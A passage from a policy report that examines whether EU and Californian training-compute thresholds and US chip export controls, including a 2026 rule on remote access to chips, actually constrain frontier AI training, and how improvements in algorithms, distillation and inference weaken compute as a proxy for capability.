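These duties arise at different times. Notification under EU law can come before the training run, and SB 53 can apply to a developer once training has started, though several of its duties are tied to release. Compliance depends almost entirely on developers, who also measure their own compute. The EU's AI Office can ask for documents, but none of these laws puts it or any American agency in charge of metering compute inside the data centre.

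None of these laws requires an official to approve a training run. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, which might include retraining part of the model. But such an order would come only after a request, an assessment and a decision, and the run in the earlier example finishes in 89 days. The Commission says it prefers informal cooperation during training, which could work faster if the developer is willing.

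The threshold also triggers duties that can concern things compute does not measure. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the duty to reduce the risk of losing control of a model would give the second laboratory in the earlier example a legal reason to repair its tasks and grader, because that duty applies from the start of pre-training. The compute figure only determines who has the duty. The laboratory may still leave its grader unchanged if neither it nor the AI Office notices the problem.

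### Developers near the line

If compute thresholds influenced the size of training runs, more models than expected would probably fall just below them. There appears to be no published evidence of this, or of any developer shrinking, splitting or rescheduling a run to avoid a threshold. Ansari lists ways developers could build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models.

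The lack of evidence does not prove that no developer has deliberately stayed under the threshold. Many developers keep their training compute secret, and the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows would make any cluster of models just under the line hard to detect. But few companies would have much to gain. A developer planning to use 10²⁶ FLOP would have to give up nine-tenths of its compute to escape the European presumption of systemic risk, while one planning to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ would have to give up less than a tenth. The incentive is stronger for developers that release their models free under open-source licences, because they lose their exemption from some EU documentation duties if their models have systemic risk.

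The Act also gave developers a reason to release models early. Those that put a general-purpose model on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while the rules applied to later models immediately. Again, there seems to be no evidence that any company rushed out a nearly finished model to gain the extra two years.

### When a duty to report changes conduct

A reporting duty can change what a company does even if no official responds to the report. A developer has to plan a training run carefully and keep records to estimate its compute in advance, and it has to forecast what the model will be able to do if it wants to argue that the model is an exception. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and publication adds pressure from customers and journalists. These effects depend on the company learning something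 from preparing the report or caring what readers think, so a company that already knows its compute total and has no reputation to protect can report without changing what it does.

The year between the start of the European duties and the start of enforcement is the nearest thing to a test of voluntary compliance. The Commission offered a voluntary code of practice as a way to demonstrate compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The companies that signed probably did so partly because they were promised lighter supervision and knew fines were coming. Signing doesn't show that a company trained its models any differently.

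However, more than 30 companies had neither published detailed summaries nor joined the AI Office's informal talks when they received questions about their training content. Some may have had until 2027 to comply because their models were already on the market, so not all of them were necessarily in violation. Even so, their inaction suggests that a published duty without a penalty did not lead every company to act, as the earlier example of an unenforced speed limit would lead one to expect.

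SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company writes that it will stop a training run when a model shows a certain ability, continuing the run could break state law. However, the company writes its own commitments and can make them vague. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the roughly $70 million that a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost at 2024 prices.

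## Whether training compute still indicates what a model can do

The laws in force use training compute to pick out models that may be dangerous, and some stricter proposals would limit it to stop anyone from building such models. Both uses rest on an argument with three premises:

1. Nobody can build a model at the frontier, meaning one about as capable as the best in existence, without a large amount of training compute.
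2. The relation between compute and capability is stable enough for legislators to write a number into a rule.
3. Developers can't quickly replace compute with something else.

If all of this is true, a government can tell roughly which models are the most capable by observing training compute, and it can limit what models can do by limiting that compute. A threshold depends less on this being true than a cap does, because officials can correct a threshold's mistakes by examining models that fall below it, whereas a cap fails as soon as somebody builds a dangerous model with less compute than the cap allows.

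### Hooker's critique

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes a similar case to policymakers. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in how threshold rules turn out.

Some of her evidence comes from small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. These comparisons show that size is a poor guide to capability, but training compute also depends on how much text a model is trained on. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number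 of training tokens, a model of 8 billion parameters uses as much compute as one of 176 billion if its developer trains it on 22 times as much text. Some of the small models' progress may therefore have come from longer training, which a measure of training compute would include.

Hooker's other arguments don't depend on model size. Developers can get more out of each operation by removing duplicates and poor text from the data. With little extra training compute, they can also teach a model to follow instructions, use tools or look up documents. A new architecture can change the relation between compute and capability altogether. Hooker thinks forecasts based on designs that predated deep neural networks would probably have failed after 2012, when convolutional networks transformed image recognition.

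The amount of compute that matters also differs between fields. The revoked US order set a lower threshold for biological models, and one such model exceeded it by a factor of six without appearing to pose a new kind of risk. A developer could also have avoided that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data.

In a direct reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. They consider this good enough for an initial filter, and they think Hooker misdescribes laws that use compute in roughly that way. They also expect any weakening of the relation to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust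 the threshold.

The two sides recommend fairly similar things. Hooker would combine several measures into a risk index, while Heim and Koessler would use compute first and then test what the model can do. They differ mostly over how fast the relation between training compute and capability is changing, and there is more evidence about that now than in 2024.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the models of 2026

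For years the leading language models were consistently those with the most training compute, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out in defence of thresholds. OpenAI broke the pattern in 2025 with GPT-5, which very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, although the exact figures are uncertain, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 still outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, including PhD-level science questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend of earlier GPT models.

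*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the newsletter writer tmychow, suggests that extra pre-training was still improving models. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because they came out so close together, the differences between them should mostly reflect compute. tmychow used them to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain over GPT-4 from ten times the pre-training compute, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction.

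Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 units to 110. Another tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. A developer can therefore increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only about doubling the total, but the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five. Xiaomi used roughly half as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on its larger MiMo-V2.6 model, so it has little room left to scale reinforcement learning without greatly raising the total. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to using more compute than its predecessor, but there appears to be no public figure to confirm this.

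Other developers have built strong models with much smaller runs. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum post, estimates that the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 each took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. Xiaomi's 2026 model took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. All three pre-training runs are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the largest runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and says that compute for the most intensive models has been growing about fivefold a year.

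The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Frontier developers still use a great deal of compute, but the most capable model is no longer always the one trained with the most, and a developer can get fairly close to its capabilities with a training run that would have cost about $2 million at 2024 prices.

### How fast the required compute falls

Algorithmic efficiency improves when a better training recipe reaches the same performance with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that it improves by a factor of roughly 3 to 4 each year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

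Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of 6. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and assumed that

capability = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, in each of which Meta had used a single recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

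This result depends heavily on *k*. One Llama family gives a 4-fold improvement per year and another gives 20-fold, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that much of the gain called "algorithmic" may come from better data.

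The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a much higher rate, with efficiency improving 16 to 60 times a year. It fits a trend to the models that were most efficient for their time between 2023 and 2025, and includes gains from post-training. This rate applies to catching up with existing capabilities. A developer who is catching up can copy published methods and learn from stronger models, neither of which helps the developer who reaches a capability first.

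The table shows what it would take in 2026 to train a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. The last column assumes 10,000 A100s at 50% utilisation.

| Improvement per year | Compute needed in 2026 | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ FLOP | 74 days |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 days |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 days |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP | 7 hours |
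| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 30 minutes |

Even at the lowest of these rates, matching a model trained right at the EU's threshold in 2024 would take far less compute than the threshold in 2026. At 16 times a year, it would take less than 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's indicator for whether a model is general-purpose. The last row is hard to believe as a measure of general ability. Developers can train on material that resembles well-known tests, so part of the measured improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

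Every row also assumes that small and large training runs become more efficient at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the period's main innovations from small models, one at a time and together. Even with allowances for innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that scale.

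Most of the remaining gain seems to have come from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with the transformers behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350, but this is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The study also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023.

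If Gundlach and colleagues are right, companies with large clusters benefit most from better methods, and a limit on compute would slow the improvements that make the limit obsolete. Researchers limited to small runs might not recognise a good idea if its advantage appears only in large ones. They also need compute to look for ideas. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* summarises media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A shortage of chips may therefore push engineers to look for more efficient methods while making those methods harder to find.

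The second premise is false if it means that a given amount of training compute can correspond to the same level of capability for years. The speed at which this relationship changes is much less certain, and serious estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten a year.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation lets a developer use somebody else's training compute, because a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student may learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than a single correct word. If the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP and the student took 3 × 10²⁴, the student's own total is 3% of the teacher's and is a poor guide to what the student can do. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick,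 points out that the student could be nearly as capable as its teacher. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because compute used elsewhere may strongly affect such models' capabilities.

Distillation is a serious problem for a limit that covers only some developers, because the others can go on training teacher models. It matters less if the limit covers everyone, because somebody has to train the first model with a given ability, and a student model mostly inherits what its teacher can already do. Even then, existing teachers would remain available, and other developers could catch up with them using very little compute. Epoch AI reports that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. Distillation is probably one reason.

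### Spending compute on the answer

A user can also get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes solves the problem and somebody can recognise the correct answer.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that training compute thresholds could fail entirely, because users could add enough inference compute to make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. It also describes limits to this method. Someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the inference compute might be unable to use most of it well, since performance reaches plateaus that take substantial research to overcome.

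Ansari found in a September 2026 survey that no existing threshold covers inference. The survey also suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that makes heavy use of inference. The amount of training compute that inference can replace probably varies a great deal between tasks.

Inference is hard to regulate through limits on training compute, because even intensive use of a model on one problem takes far less compute than training. At about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters that makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each uses 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is one fifty-millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. Neither a threshold nor a cap on training would stop someone from using a model this intensively on one important problem. Doing the same for a billion problems would take 2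 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a limit on chips could still restrict such use at scale. Counting inference toward a training threshold would not be easy, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model.

Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pre-training to be unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute scaling, partly because some of these techniques work better on larger models. GPT-5 looks like a counterexample. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. With *k* at 0.168 and the same training recipe, that gain would have taken e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times as much training compute. But the high setting also uses more inference compute, so training may not explain the whole gain. GPT-4.5's extra pre-training may also have been useful, since the model might have been better still if OpenAI had given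 it the same post-training as GPT-5.

These substitutes weaken the third premise more than the others. Post-training, distillation and inference have all replaced some pre-training compute within a year or two. But post-training and inference use a lot of compute at large scale, and distillation depends on compute that somebody else used earlier.

### An outdated number or an irrelevant quantity

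The evidence supports the claim that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, but not the conclusion critics of compute rules sometimes draw from it, that compute no longer matters.

As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models, while cheaper chips and larger budgets push many unremarkable ones above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10²⁶. Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute governance, accept that progress in hardware and software will erode many of its mechanisms.

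A threshold that moves automatically would solve part of the problem. Hooker suggests setting it at a percentile of the models released each year, and Heim and Koessler mention a line at one-tenth of the largest training run. Suppose the largest run grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient. Each year, models just below the Heim and Koessler line would then improve as much as if they had 15 times the compute and methods had stayed the same. The threshold would keep up with the leading companies, but increasingly capable models would go unexamined. That is acceptable if the main danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before, or if society learns to cope with older ones, but not if a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, stays dangerous however many models have it.

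Another option is to adjust the compute count for the quality of the training recipe, which gives a measure researchers call effective compute. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now, because there is no agreed way to measure it and measuring it requires testing a trained model, so the result would come too late for a notice given before the training run.

In Ho and colleagues' data, the models within each Llama family that were trained with more compute were more capable. For compute to no longer matter, developers with little of it would have to do as well as those with a lot, which these data don't show. Better methods help a developer with a small cluster, but a rival with a large one can usually use the same methods.

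This advantage can be measured in time. Suppose two developers use equally good methods and one has a tenth of the other's compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the smaller developer reaches the larger one's present level in about 25 months. At sixfold it takes 15 months, and at sixtyfold about 7. The larger developer also improves during that time, so the gap may not close. A fixed cap on everyone's training compute similarly delays a given capability without ruling it out. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a government that wanted to hold models at the level 10²⁵ FLOP produced in 2024 would have had to lower the cap to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP by 2026.

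## Chip export controls and the limit on rented computing

American export controls limit who may obtain AI chips and, since November 2026, who may rent large numbers of them abroad, but they do not limit the compute used in a training run. They work mainly through chip sellers and data centre operators, because the developers they are meant to hold back are foreign companies that do not have to report to American regulators.

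### From a chip's specifications to a licence

An exporter first checks whether its product is controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists advanced AI chips that meet certain performance criteria under the code 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The exporter then checks where the product is going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If that combination requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews some kinds of application with a presumption of denial and others case by case.

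A sale that needs no licence on these grounds may still need one because of what the buyer will do with the chips. These end-use rules apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of a restricted use, which in export law includes awareness that the use is highly probable. After the first sale, American law also covers shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a single country. It applies to many chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia can remain under American jurisdiction.

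### Chips designed to stay under the limits

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if its speed multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, at 4,992 and 600. Nvidia then introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same arithmetic speed but a data link of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100.

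The A800's slower link to other chips made large training runs less efficient, because the chips in a cluster have to wait for each other's results. But engineers can reduce the waiting by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less, and the A800 could still do arithmetic as fast as the A100.

About a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about data links. A chip now falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 mm², so its density is about 19. If Nvidia had divided the design into four smaller chips, each would have had a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800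 threshold, but a density of still about 19. The second test therefore stops a company from selling a controlled chip in pieces.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, which kept it out of both this class and a lower one for slower chips. It also had faster memory than the H100, which helps a model generate text quickly. Nvidia could make this improvement because the limits covered only arithmetic speed. BIS added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), and the government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025.

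### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H200

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, and a separate licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes. The rule made exceptions for favoured countries and small orders. Each year, a customer could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

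The Diffusion Rule also covered rented computing, though mostly through controls on the finished model. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a cloud provider could in some cases be helping a customer break the law if the customer trained a model on rented chips and then exported the model. The provider was supposed to ask about the customer's plans.

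Exporters had until mid-May 2025 to comply with the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and allied governments. The older controls remained in place. One, from late 2023, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is in another country. BIS reminded exporters of this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

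The US government relaxed its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026. BIS used to refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 by default, but it now reviews some of these applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), include tests of every shipment by an independent American laboratory and checks by the buyer to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

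Total shipments of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. If American customers take 600,000 units of a chip, Chinese customers can receive up to 300,000. By Ashby's test this is weak control of the quantity, because the limit rises with American sales. The cap keeps Chinese purchases of that chip below American purchases, but it doesn't hold Chinese training compute at any particular level.

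### The limit on rented computing

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review (2026).

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres. It took effect three days later as an interim final rule, which applies while the agency is still collecting public comments. According to the agency's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by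 BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

The central provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips those companies can access. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which share work and data over a network as if they were one facility.

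The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre operator in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later uses them to rent a Chinese company more computing power than the limit allows, whoever holds the chips needs a licence, even if somebody else imported them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American companies operating data centres abroad are not exempt. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country.

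A second provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use. Companies with American parents are exempt if their suppliers send BIS a monthly report listing the recipient, the quantity and the TPP. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The new limit on access is less than half the yearly allowance for small orders under the Diffusion Rule. It also does not grow with time, whereas a customer with a yearly allowance could have accumulated about 5,100 H100s in three years.

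### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. The number is smaller for newer chips, and the National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s would exceed it. Because BIS set the limit in units of performance, better chips reduce the number a data centre may supply but leave the total performance allowed almost unchanged.

The rate follows from the definition of TPP. Dividing by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the chips spend 40% of their time on useful work, a run of 90 days performs

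7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With 8-bit arithmetic, the total could reach 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same TPP.

The limit applies to the rate of computing, so a developer that can wait may reach any total. The table shows how long various training runs would take just under the limit, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| Training compute | Comparison | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
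| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Estimated pre-training of DeepSeek-R1-0528 or Kimi K2 | 116 days |
| 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Estimated pre-training of Xiaomi's larger MiMo-V2.6 | 293 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 386 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Californian and New York thresholds | 10.6 years |

Progress in training methods discourages very long runs. Suppose a developer must finish by a certain date, fixes its method when the run begins, and expects methods to become *g* times as efficient each year. Starting later leaves time for fewer operations but allows a better method. The best length for the run is 1/ln *g* years, which is about 11 months if efficiency improves threefold a year and less than 7 months if it improves sixfold. At the maximum permitted rate, these runs would total 8.6 × 10²⁴ and 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit on rate therefore works a little like a cap on the total, below 10²⁵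 FLOP. The cap is soft because a developer that can improve its method partway through has less reason to stop, and developers can achieve more with the same number of operations as methods improve.

BIS claims that the rule prevents the use of these chips at a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models. That is roughly right for a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP at one data centre, but too strong for a model such as Kimi K2, which a company could pre-train in about four months without exceeding the limit. Elsewhere in the document, BIS writes more modestly that the restrictions will "undermine" such training.

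A company could also rent from several operators. If it rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres, no operator would exceed the limit, yet the company would have 7,000 chips, enough for about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. To use them all for one pre-training run, it would have to connect the sites, which might then count as linked. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, because most of the sites could generate attempts separately and send back only the text. It is unclear whether ten sites linked only by their customer's software are "linked data centres", and the operators might not know about each other.

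The limit on rented computing is low compared with the existing trade. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that China could have remote access to computing power equal to about a million H100s by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Keeping each facility below the limit would mean spreading that much computing over more than 1,300 facilities.

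### Checking the customer's customers

A chip supplier has to find out who will use its chips. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data centre's own know-your-customer checks before a sale, including whether any customer has owners in the restricted countries. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Suppliers that don't need a licence must still warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

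Under this presumption, a supplier that cannot get answers has to apply for a licence or give up the sale. Without it, the supplier would do better by not asking, because ignorance is a defence under a rule that applies only to what a company knows.

Nvidia had already set its own limit in early November, when it told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could meet that condition while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the number the new rule allows without a licence.

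The checks must also cover work that customers do for others. A licence is required when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models for companies from the restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a locally owned company in Singapore rented 2,000 H100s to train a model for a firm in Beijing, an ownership check would find nothing wrong, so the data centre's operator would have to ask what the model is for and who will receive it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators a right to this information.

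The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, and must not generate new content. The exporter must also report the arrangement to BIS. This exemption depends more than any other part of the rule on what the chips are used for. A social media company could use the same cluster for recommendations during the day and to train a language model at night, and neither the number of chips nor the customer's identity would reveal the change.

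### Whether export law covers a service

The main legal dispute is whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can regulate the renting of a chip that stays where it is. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the agency regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and restrict them when the item is for a use the government considers a threat, as BIS summarizes the law in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). BIS calls the new limit a logical extension of this system. A Chinese company already needed a licence to receive the chips, and renting them gives it much the same benefit.

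BIS took a different view in 2009, when it advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale sees this history as a reason to doubt that BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

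BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. Its case is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese companies above the limit, because the chips cross a border and export law routinely restricts the buyer's intended use. The case is weaker when a data centre that has owned its chips for two years signs a contract with a new customer, because the only change is who sends instructions to the machines.

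The agency goes further and claims that some of this renting was already illegal. Since 2023 the regulations have required a licence for chips exported "for" a company with a Chinese parent. BIS now reads this as including any company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing remotely, and advises suppliers that broke the older rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. Examples show how the two tests fit together:

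| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Share | Aggregate TPP | Control that applies, as BIS reads the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Older rule |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 31.7 million | New limit |
| 20,000 | 700 | 3.5% | 11.1 million | Neither |

Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) notes that the older rule may make even the arrangement in the last row legally uncertain if the customer rents whole physical servers, because the customer is then the exclusive user of each one.

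Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that, under the rule, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift. The threat makes more sense as a commercial one, because a data centre that ignores the deadline might be unable to buy its next generation of chips. The training run in the earlier example, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 A100s, takes 89 days, so a Chinese company that started it on rented chips just before the rule took effect could finish before the deadline, if its contract qualifies for the transition period.

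### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Export law can also apply to AI after training. In June 2026, the US government used it to suspend access to Anthropic models. When issuing such an order, the government can consider what a model can actually do, rather than guess from the number of chips as it must with a chip control. But by then the developer has already chosen the data, the rewards and the size of the training run, and suspending access doesn't change the weights.

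Such an order might affect later training by other companies, because a developer that loses access to a strong model can no longer distil it. It might also make a developer more cautious about its next model. Both effects depend on how companies respond.

### What the limit controls

The November rule limits the processing rate available to a group of companies at one data centre or several linked ones. It does not distinguish between training and inference, apart from the provision on training for others and the exemption for recommender systems. It does not regulate the training objective, the data or the order of learning. Nor does it affect American developers' own training, or the chips that Chinese companies already have in China.

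The rule can apply before a training run, when a supplier sells the chips, and during one, because the data centre needs a licence for as long as it provides access to them. By contrast, the European and American thresholds let a developer continue once it has given notice. BIS can also treat applications differently according to the customer and the purpose, which gives it more possible responses than a fixed number would.

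Compliance depends much less on the Chinese developer's choice than it would under a reporting duty, but it depends a great deal on the operator's. An operator may lose a large customer by complying, and its main reason to comply is that it will need American chips again. Private data centres and suppliers collect the information, and BIS sees it in licence applications, in monthly reports or when it asks. They can measure the processing rate precisely, but a customer can hide its owners behind other companies, and the purpose of a run is even harder to establish.

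If someone exceeds the limit, BIS can refuse licences, restrict the data centre's future purchases or place the companies involved on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions under the rule. These measures may take months, and none lets US officials halt a training run. The data centre operator can do that within minutes by closing the customer's account.

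## What chip controls have done to AI training in China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have kept training large models. Their record is the closest thing to a test of whether limiting access to chips changes training. The controls could affect training in five ways, but each of these effects could also have another cause.

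| Possible effect | What would support it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller runs | Less training compute than the developer wanted | Less money, or methods that need less compute |
| Different chips | Training on slower or Chinese-made chips | Government pressure to buy domestic products |
| Different methods | Designs that suit the permitted chips | The wish to save money |
| Different places | Training in data centres outside China | Cheaper land or power |
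| Later dates | Postponed models, or a long lag behind American ones | Ordinary engineering trouble |

A developer's explanation of why it used fewer chips or an unusual method is therefore more informative than the fact that it did so. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has published such an explanation.

### DeepSeek-V3

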